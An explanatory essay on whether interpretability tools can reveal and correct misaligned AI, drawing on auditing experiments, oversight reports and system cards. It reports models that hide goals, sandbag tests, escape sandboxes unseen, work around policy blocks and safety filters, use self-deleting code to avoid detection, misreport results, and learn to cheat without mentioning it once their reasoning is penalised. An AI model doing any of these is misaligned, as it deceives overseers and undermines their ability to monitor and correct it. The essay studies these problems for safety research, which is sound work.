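Gao's replacement tests, in which an explanation stands in for part of the model, check whether researchers understand the whole. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much performance a model loses when the best sparse autoencoders of the time are used for such a replacement. Replacing the activations at just one layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tigges and colleagues' replacement test is more encouraging, but it covers only one neuron at a time.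 A high score for an entire model would answer much of Hilton's objection.

The difficulty so far is mostly volume, as in Olah's comparison with the Linux kernel. The neurons that Cammarata describes respond to familiar things like cars, ships and common phrases, not alien concepts. This is more encouraging than finding concepts nobody could learn, because AI assistants can help with volume. But the models containing these neurons are not superintelligent, so it is still unclear what neurons would represent in a system whose concepts went beyond human ones.

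### Less of the reasoning in writing

Written reasoning was becoming less informative while researchers were becoming more hopeful about reading neurons. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor et al., 2026), a report based partly on interviews with 25 experts. *Loss of Oversight* identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, concludes that current oversight relies on properties that future systems may lack, including reasoning in text and internal representations that humans can interpret.

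One of them is a change to *latent reasoning*, in which a model does all its thinking in its internal state and writes none of it down. The experts disagreed about whether such designs would become dominant, how far models use non-human concepts, and how much this use matters. Taylor regards methods for looking inside models as a promising fallback, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. The report's estimates of likelihood and severity cover only the period before AI fully automates AI research, so they don't apply to systems far beyond human ability.

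By December the institute had measurements, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

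Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though doing so over tens of thousands of words remains difficult. The institute did not measure how often models do this without instructions.

In another test, the institute told models to escape from simulated *sandboxes*, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

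Taylor expects many of the properties that oversight relies on to weaken as developers scale up training and models become more capable, unless somebody intervenes. This may be hard to avoid, because developers might have to give up some capability or find another reason for models to write their thoughts down.

These results don't show that models have begun to think in ways that humans can't follow. A maths problem that takes a student 40 minutes has a solution the student can understand, but the model didn't write one. People could still understand the reasoning if they had access to it, and better tools for reading activations could in principle restore that access. The lack of written reasoning would matter more if a superintelligence did use alien concepts, because a written attempt to explain them would be among the most useful things it could give its readers, and models are becoming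 less dependent on writing.

### What result would settle the question

Researchers could look for the fall in interpretability that Olah predicted by extending the AlphaZero study to a series of systems, from somewhat below the best humans to far above them. For each system, they would collect concepts that another AI can learn, give human experts a fixed amount of teaching, and then test the experts on new cases. Suppose the experts learn 60 of every 100 such concepts from a system at their own level. If they still learn nearly 60 from a system far above them, its concepts are not becoming alien, at least in that field. If they learn only 10 while the other AI learns just as well as before, most of the concepts can be taught to an AI but not to people.

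Giving people and an AI pupil the same lessons on a network's concepts would help show why people fail to understand the network. Today, nobody can tell whether the concepts are beyond people or the tools for extracting them are immature. If the AI pupil learns a concept that people can't, the tools have extracted something real, and the remaining difficulty is on the human side. More time or a better teacher might still help people learn it, so their failure would be less conclusive than a success.

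A test of the whole system would be harder to pass. Readers would write down their explanation in advance, and other researchers would then check the readers' predictions in new situations of the researchers' choosing, including rare ones. The researchers would also replace parts of the network with the explanation and measure how much of the network's ability remained. For superintelligence, the important question is whether these scores hold steady as systems become more capable, given the same amount of the readers' time. Readers could use AI assistants if people tested the assistants on networks whose workings they already knew.

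Chess would be a good first test of whether people understand a system less well as it becomes more capable, since programs of every strength already exist. If experts understood the strongest programs as well as the weaker ones, that would not prove that people could follow a superintelligence's plans for a health service. A steep fall in understanding would be more informative, because experts who can't keep up in a game with a visible board and a known goal are unlikely to do better where they have neither.

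## Whether looking inside reveals misalignment that behaviour hides

People might be able to catch a system deceiving them by recognising the few parts of its network that reveal the deception, without understanding the whole system. Researchers test this with *auditing experiments*. One team trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The first team knows the answer, so it can check whether the investigators are right.

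Some investigators can only chat with the model, while others can also control the exact text it continues, search its training data, read and alter its activations, or retrain it. Comparing their results shows how much each kind of access helps.

### A model that exploited its graders

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a well-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden goal was to get high scores from *reward models*, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the experiment with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, say the model acquired this goal in two stages. It first learned from documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate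 and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

Investigators could easily notice chocolate in an unlikely recipe, but to win they had to find out that the model had added it to exploit supposed biases it knew about. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams succeeded.

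People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore had an AI agent play it in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. The agent found the goal in 13 per cent of its attempts, and often fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

Some of these agents could inspect the model's internals, but it is unclear how much that helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes depended crucially on access to the training data. Bricken and colleagues' agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents about the invented paper, but failed with one trained without them. The tool may have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating documents, in which case it would be much less useful if a model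 developed a bad goal that no document described.

### Why sparse autoencoders missed the goal

A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of *features*, each of which is a direction in the space of possible activations. It describes an activation *x* by giving each feature a strength (*f*₁, *f*₂ and so on), and nearly all the strengths are zero. Leaving aside a constant, it then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions (*d*₁, *d*₂ and so on) in those proportions:

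rebuilt *x* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

In a standard version, training makes the following total as small as possible:

(squared distance between *x* and rebuilt *x*) + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The distance penalises inaccuracy, the sum of the strengths penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers infer what a feature means from the passages that activate it most.

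A sparse autoencoder can detect only the concepts it has features for, and it may never learn a feature for a concept that is rare in its training data. The one that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the biases of reward models. The agents that used it learned about the model's individual habits, which they could have discovered by chatting with the model, but not about the goal that connected those habits.

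Google DeepMind was disappointed with sparse autoencoders in 2025 for a different reason. Its team already knew what it wanted to detect, and the tool did better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. But when nobody knows what to look for, nobody can tell whether the important feature is missing.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

A single hidden goal is a narrow test, so Sheshadri and colleagues created 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. These include favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety. They trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each attempt it could name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any was right.

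| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words were fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods, in which a second AI model generates a wide range of prompts. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questions rarely revealed this. When an agent testing the model had it write the user's side of the conversation, the model often produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

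White-box tools helped with some models. On the easiest version, which had learned its behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models that had learned from example conversations, they changed the rate by only about one percentage point. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse. Altering activations to encourage honesty did the most harm, because the models then often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

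These results depend on how a particular agent used the tools, so they may understate the tools' abilities. One model secretly faked solutions to impossible programming tasks. Sparse autoencoders found features in it about competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have made the connection. The results may also understate what the black-box tools can do. When the agent had to write its own texts for the model to continue, it did not use the tool at all in two-thirds of the attempts.

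### Turning an activation into text

An investigator has to interpret a sparse autoencoder's features before they are any use. The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic used to examine Mythos 5 after the 2026 break-ins, produces sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it like this:

1. They run the target model on some text and copy an activation from one of its layers.
2. A copy of the model, the *verbaliser*, receives a prompt in which the activation takes the place of one of the words. It writes a short description.
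3. A shortened copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and produces a new list of numbers.
4. The training program measures the squared distance between the new list and the original activation. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this distance, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that led to a small one.

They repeat this over a large amount of text, and score the result with this formula:

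score = 1 − (average error ÷ average error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the autoencoder's error is 3, the score is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The two copies start at about 0.3 to 0.4 and finish at 0.6 to 0.8. They start above zero because they were already trained on summaries that another Claude model wrote.

Because the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, the two copies could develop a private code that, for example, stored information in the order of the sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

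They also tested whether the descriptions captured something the model used. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description suggested that it was planning to rhyme this with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, and some of the other outputs were odd.

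### What the descriptions added to an audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave the new tool to an agent investigating the model that exploited its graders. Without access to the training data, the agent found the hidden goal in 12 to 15 per cent of its attempts, according to Anthropic. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations, and found that they attributed the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

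This is better evidence for looking inside than the earlier results, because the agent could not have found the invented paper by searching for it. But the researchers trained the tool on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same model had already found signs of the goal. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Without such earlier work, someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to try many layers or guess which one to use.

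Simple searching could also do better than the new tool. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the documents about the paper, found those documents almost at once, and the descriptions did not help them further. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they assumed the fault came from the later stages and looked there.

Bricken and colleagues' pooled result suggests that a success rate of 15 per cent is less discouraging if investigators can make many attempts. But most of the reports would still be wrong, and investigators in a real audit would have no answer key to check them against.

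### Suspicions that a model keeps to itself

Natural language autoencoders have been more useful for detecting evaluation awareness. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and didn't mention a test in its reasoning. But the autoencoder's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Someone who read only the transcript might have taken the refusal as good evidence of how the model would behave in a real situation.

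Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs in 16 evaluations that the model suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 points from each response and counted the response as test-aware if the description of any point indicated this suspicion. More than 5 per cent of responses were test-aware in ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never said that it suspected a test. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while writing code, 16 per cent of responses were test-aware.

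Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the figures changed as expected. They were higher for evaluations than for real use. They rose when the researchers strengthened the model's internal signal for being tested, and fell when they weakened it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic lowered the figure or left it the same, although several differences were too small to be reliable.

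The tool is therefore reasonable for comparing one test with another, but not for measuring how often a model suspects it is being tested. In the blackmail evaluation, it detected less awareness than the model openly expressed. It sampled only fifty points in a response thousands of words long, and even the descriptions of activations right beside the model's stated suspicions didn't include them.

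The researchers also admit that the descriptions often include false details, such as phrases that do not appear in the text the model was reading. Broad themes and claims that recur at several points are more reliable. People can check a claim about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for a claim about the model's thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* notes that if the text is a recipe and the description mentions dogs, the description is probably wrong, but nobody can rule out that the model was representing dogs.

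The verbaliser might also infer something itself and report it as though the activation contained it. It might be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every activation becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### When internal evidence changed the verdict

Developers now use these tools on models they plan to release, and report the results in *system cards*, documents that describe the tests run on a new model. In a few cases, the internal evidence pointed to a different explanation from the one the model's behaviour suggested.

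Before the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one example, a user asked it to do a sum with a calculator tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. Descriptions of its internal activity suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and had gone back to its own answer. References to deception appeared only as it wrote the number, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone, even though its behaviour looked like a deliberate lie. They confirmed part of this account by tracing which internal features had most influenced the answer. Those features came from sparse autoencoders, which can therefore be useful for checking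 an explanation even if they are poor at suggesting one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a more serious case, in which a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows in a live database. In its written reasoning, the model considered either working around the block or handing the task back to the user, and it then worked around the block without asking. Anyone reading the transcript would conclude that it had knowingly exceeded its authority. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model believed the user had already approved the deletion, though nobody had. Anthropic lists such imagined consent as a recurring pattern, which makes it less likely that the tool's descriptions were wrong. Still, a false belief in permission is not entirely innocent if the model tends to form one whenever it needs permission.

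In another case, the internal evidence made the model look worse. Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that its method would count one receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and mention the overlap, but it never mentioned the overlap. It may have forgotten, but as it wrote this reasoning, the descriptions contained the phrase "the grader likely won't care", although neither the task nor the model's text mentioned a grader.

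Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an early version of the model that used self-deleting code to give itself file permissions it wasn't supposed to have. In a code comment, the model gave a plausible reason for the deletion, which was to keep later file comparisons clean. The description of the model's internal activity read "cleanup to avoid detection". The model had already called its method "sneaky" in its own text, so people had reason to be suspicious without looking inside. The internal evidence helped with the narrower question of whether the model was tidying up or hiding something.

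These findings also depend on how people interpret them. When a safety filter blocked another early version of Mythos Preview, the model planned a way round it, and features related to secrecy and policy violations became active. But the written descriptions suggested it considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic's detailed analysis concluded that the features showed only that the model was getting round a check, not that it thought this was wrong. Elsewhere, however, the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* says the internal evidence from these episodes indicates that the model was aware its actions were deceptive.

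Different internal tools can also disagree. Anthropic built a probe for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, and its results correlated only weakly with those from the written descriptions. In a training task where the model deleted a test file, the descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10 per cent of the points examined, while the sparse autoencoder showed no sign of one. Anthropic trusted the descriptions because there were so many of them, and suspected that the sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That may be right, but researchers have to decide which tool to trust without knowing the correct answer.

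Anthropic also checked whether Mythos Preview behaved well only because it recognised tests, by weakening the model's internal signal for being tested. Misbehaviour increased moderately. The largest increase was in helping people to misuse the model, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Even with the signal weakened, the early version tested misbehaved less than an unmodified Opus 4.6. This is moderately reassuring, although Anthropic could not weaken the signal much further without making the model's outputs degenerate.

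In the cases from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, looking inside the models helped to explain behaviour that already seemed suspicious. Automated tests had detected the misreported sum, and Anthropic chose the Opus 5 transcripts largely because its behavioural monitors had flagged them. Finding misalignment in a model whose behaviour looks perfectly good is harder, and that is what people would most need to do with a deceptive superintelligence.

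### Models that underperform on purpose

Models that deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, a behaviour called *sandbagging*, are closer to that harder case because they look like harmless, less able models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators studied ten methods of detecting sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that might be mistaken for signs of sandbagging. A second team had to tell them apart.

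The second team had 160 hours and was not allowed to retrain the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accusing all three harmless ones. Guessing would have done better on average. Methods that used only the models' outputs were the most misleading. Probes of the activations did better and correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models, but they also raised false alarms, and the team found it hard to know when to trust them.

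In a second phase, the team could also train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team's final score was two out of five. Removing the fault was easier than finding out which models had it, as with the hidden backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues studied.

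Anthropic did much better with an easier task. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and did not accuse either of two harmless ones. But those saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, whereas the models in the institute's experiment came from a team that was trying to defeat the investigators.

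Five models and one team of investigators are too few to give reliable success rates for any method. The institute also tried some methods, including sparse autoencoders, only after the investigators knew the answers. The experiment does show that looking inside a model can provide correct evidence that people fail to use because they have no good way to tell it from false alarms.

### Planted goals and clean results

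All these experiments use planted faults, which may be easier to find than faults that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief training on a single behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a network. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might be spread much more widely. Before being trained not to confess, many of their models readily disclosed the planted behaviour when asked.

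Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbagging models were made by people trying to fool the investigators, whereas nobody designs an accidental fault. Models trained directly to underperform don't need to reason about when to do it, but a model that did need to might reveal this in its written reasoning. But it might also notice the investigation and adapt to it. So nobody knows whether investigators would find natural faults more or less often than planted ones.

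When an audit finds no fault, the more important figure is how often audits miss faults that are there. If an agent finds a hidden goal in only 15 per cent of its attempts, a single failed attempt is likely even when the model has one. In *AuditBench*, the agent missed 42 per cent of the hidden behaviours even with the best tool. On the most difficult models, it missed about 78 per cent on average across all the tools, despite having ten guesses each time. The agent also knew that there was something to find, whereas a real investigator has to decide when to stop looking.

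A positive finding is worth more than an audit that finds nothing, because it gives researchers a lead to follow up. When the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 was answering English questions in Russian because it took the user for a Russian speaker, researchers searched its training data and found English translations of prompts paired with answers still in the original language. This gave them evidence that didn't depend on the tool.

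The auditors in these experiments were also more capable than the models they investigated, an advantage people would lack with a superintelligence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, investigated a version of Haiku 3.5, a much older and weaker model. None of the experiments shows how often an auditor would succeed against a system far more capable than itself.

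## Whether understanding a system lets people correct it

Suppose researchers audit a misaligned superintelligence and discover what goal it is pursuing. If they can use that knowledge to correct the goal, the misalignment is a temporary problem, and they end up with a system that is both aligned and interpretable. If they can't, the knowledge is only a warning, as Yudkowsky argues, and its value depends on whether anybody acts on it.

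Developers can already respond to a warning by discarding a model or retraining it. Editing the model's goal directly would be better, because they could keep everything else it had learned.

### Replacing the goal

The ministry's program for minimising recorded deaths would be easy to correct in this way. If an engineer made it forecast actual deaths instead, it would choose vaccination (40,000 deaths) over ending record-keeping (60,000). It could still use its knowledge of epidemics, because it stores that knowledge separately from its goal.

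Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes doing the same to a neural network, a strategy he calls "Just Retarget the Search". It has three steps:

1. Find the network's internal concept of whatever people want it to aim at, such as what its user intends.
2. Find its internal search process, meaning the part that takes a target and looks for ways to reach it.
3. Rewire the network so that the concept becomes the target of the search.

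Training can give a system a different goal from the one its developers rewarded, which researchers call the inner alignment problem. Wentworth's strategy would eliminate this problem, since people would set the goal themselves. For it to work, four things have to be true:

- The network contains a general search process that accepts different targets, and this process determines what the system does.
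- The network has a concept close enough to the intended target. Wentworth relies here on the *natural abstraction* hypothesis, that different minds studying the same world tend to form similar concepts.
- People can read the network well enough to find the process and the concept and connect them.
- People have chosen the right target.

Wentworth thinks people would probably have to build the target from the network's concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and that "user intention" might be easier to express than "human values". He also expects that they would have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, while the search was still forming, to keep a misaligned system from developing first.

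He doesn't think the strategy is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Even the corrected ministry program has a slightly wrong target, since it would coerce or deceive people if that saved lives.

### Whether there is a search to redirect

In the comments on the proposal, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the systems that matter will contain a search of this kind. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then most of the important work is deciding which plans to consider. If the ministry's system had learned to draft only plans that involve tampering with records, making it choose the draft with the fewest actual deaths would not help much.

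Wentworth replied that efficient searches use shortcuts, and that many shortcuts work for any goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to a destination helps in choosing which way to go, wherever the destination is. He also pointed out that people can take on very varied tasks. One colleague's job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

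Another reader gave the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Stockfish does search, but its speed comes from specialised knowledge about which positions lead to a win. If somebody redirected it to collect as many pawns as possible, much of that knowledge would be useless, including its entire table of solved endgames. A redirected system might therefore be much less competent at its new goal than at its old one, and lose out to systems that nobody had redirected.

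This disagreement is about how a capable network organises its computation, so evidence could settle it. Researchers don't appear to have found a general search process with a replaceable target in any language model. The nearest results are more limited. Mini and colleagues could often send their maze-solving agent to a chosen place by changing one activation, but the agent was tiny and had learned only one task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues succeeded about half the time in changing the rhyme that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning, which is a target of a sort but lasts for only one line of verse.

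Wentworth suggests that a system without such a search might not be very dangerous anyway. That is only partly reassuring, because a system made up of many specialised habits could still do a lot of damage, and people would have no single place to correct it. Shah also pointed out that the strategy needs excellent interpretability, whereas other methods can benefit from weak tools. Most corrections so far use fairly weak tools and change something less specific than a goal.

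### Finding and suppressing a bad character

Researchers discovered in 2025 that training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. After they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause. They first reproduced the effect with other kinds of bad training data, using 6,000 examples in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After being trained on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. They measured the effect with 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control humans or promoted illegal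 or unethical acts.

They then compared the model's activations before and after the bad training, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and tested each by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while it works:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

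A positive strength increases whatever the feature represents, and a negative strength reduces it. Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment. Wang and colleagues called the most powerful one the "toxic persona" because it responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour of the badly trained models. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm.

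Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice about cars, so training on such advice makes the model act more like a villain in other ways too. The toxic persona feature also gave early warning, becoming noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad and the 44 questions still showed no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when bad examples reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

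In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the result to four models whose weights are public. By steering single features, they could make aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and bring misaligned models back almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

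But the most practical fix that Wang and colleagues found was further training, which did not require looking inside the model. They trained the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Training it instead on 120 examples of good health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent, but left it more likely to write insecure code than the model trained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the general misbehaviour without fully reversing what the model had learned from the insecure code.

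Interpretability therefore helped more to diagnose the misalignment than to correct it. Wang and colleagues describe theirs as a fairly easy case, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could trigger it reliably, and were looking for the effects of brief training. They warn that so little retraining may not correct other kinds of misalignment.

### Persona vectors

*Persona vectors*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, let researchers choose a character trait first and then find its direction in the model's activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary words. Researchers collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, average the activations over each group, and subtract one average from the other.

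Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) when it flattered the user and (1, 2) when it was frank. The vector for flattery is then (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). If the activations during a new answer are (4, 1), subtracting the vector gives (2, 2), which should make the answer franker. Researchers can also use the vector to monitor the model. They multiply each activation by the matching number in the vector and add the results, and a high score is a sign of flattery. The original answer scores 4 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 7, and the steered one scores 2 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 2.

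Adjusting a model's traits with persona vectors takes much less computation than retraining, but it doesn't work for every trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method couldn't extract a vector for some traits, although researchers could recover one by using a vector from a related model. Some adjustable traits also interfered with each other when researchers combined them. The paper concludes that persona vectors are more useful for showing what training has done to a model than for adjusting its traits.

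A correction also may not last. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested five models in which researchers had built the steering into the weights. Further training could undo much of the effect on behaviour while leaving the edit almost intact, so the models had apparently learned to work around it. The effect weakened more when the training opposed it more strongly. Someone who checked only that the edit was still there would wrongly conclude that the correction was still working.

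### Traits and goals

Flattery and sarcasm are *traits*, tendencies in how a system behaves across many situations. A *goal* is a result that a system works towards, trying other means if the first fails. Correcting a trait can leave a goal unchanged. If researchers subtracted "deception" from a system whose goal was to minimise recorded deaths, it might stop secretly falsifying records and instead persuade the ministry to close the records office.

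Researchers who wanted to show that they had changed a system's goal would have to block its usual way of reaching that goal and see what it did next. A system with the new goal would look for another way to achieve it, while one that still had the old goal would go back to pursuing that goal whenever it could. The 44 questions Wang and colleagues used can't show whether a goal has changed, because each asks for a single answer and gives the model nothing to pursue. A model that says it would like to rule the world may be playing a villain, without planning to act on it.

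Much of the misalignment in current models may be closer to a trait than to a settled goal. Anthropic found no goal behind the four break-ins of 2026 other than completing the exercise, and blamed recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence conveniently. If researchers could reliably reduce such habits, current systems would be considerably safer. A superintelligence with a settled goal would be a different problem, and the evidence that people could correct such a goal by editing the system's internals comes mostly from agents in mazes.

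### When training spoils the reading

Developers could also correct a system by training it until they no longer see anything wrong. This is very tempting because reading a model's reasoning works well for catching misbehaviour. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes a monitor that read an advanced model's written reasoning during training and caught it cheating on programming tasks. It did much better than one given only the model's actions and outputs. An obvious next step would be to penalise the model whenever the monitor flags misbehaviour.

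The trouble is that a model can avoid the penalty without improving. Suppose honest work earns an average of 6 points, cheating earns 10, and the developers deduct 5 points when the reasoning mentions cheating:

| What the model does | Points for the task | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 10 | 0 | 10 |

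Honest work now scores better than open cheating, as the developers intended, but silent cheating scores best. If the model ever cheats silently by chance, training will tend to strengthen that behavior, whether or not the model intends to conceal anything.

Something like this happened at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26 per cent more common. The share of cheating that the model did not mention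 rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the amount of cheating also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 1,000 instances at the start there were 1,260 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating that the model mentioned | 888 | 801 |
| Cheating that it did not mention | 112 | 459 |
| All cheating | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On this estimate, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled, but anyone who judged the model by how often it used suspicious words would have thought the problem had more than halved.

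In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from whatever applied the penalty, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But the run was small and was not part of any released model's training, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

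Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader may not stop training from changing that reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* tests whether a penalty on a model's final output also changes its reasoning. The researchers gave a model a task it could not solve honestly, so it had to tamper with the program that checked its answer or read the answer from that program. They then penalised it for mentioning this in the short explanation it gave at the end. They did not show the grader the reasoning, but the same network writes both the reasoning and the explanation, so a habit it learns in one can carry over to the other.

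Written reasoning can become less informative even without any such penalty. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expects this to happen as models become more intelligent. There is some evidence that training can make reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe rewarding a model for reasoning that makes its own output easier to predict. The training involves no monitor that the model could learn to fool. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case because of training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. Misbehaviour still has to be corrected by another method, which is more likely to work if people can see what they are correcting.

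### The case for training on internals anyway

Training a model to satisfy a probe could make the probe unreliable in the same way. Many safety researchers therefore agree with Amodei that developers should use interpretability only as a final test, and some call training on interpretability results "the most forbidden technique".

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) argues that this rule gives up too much. At present, developers train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again, without seeing what the model learns from each example. Goodfire imagines training a model on maths solutions written in the style of a pirate. The model gets better at maths but also learns to talk like a pirate. A sparse autoencoder can break the proposed change to the network into labelled parts, some related to maths and others to pirates. If developers could accept the maths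 parts and reject the pirate parts, they could stop a model from learning unwanted lessons. Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also becomes malicious in other ways, is one such lesson.

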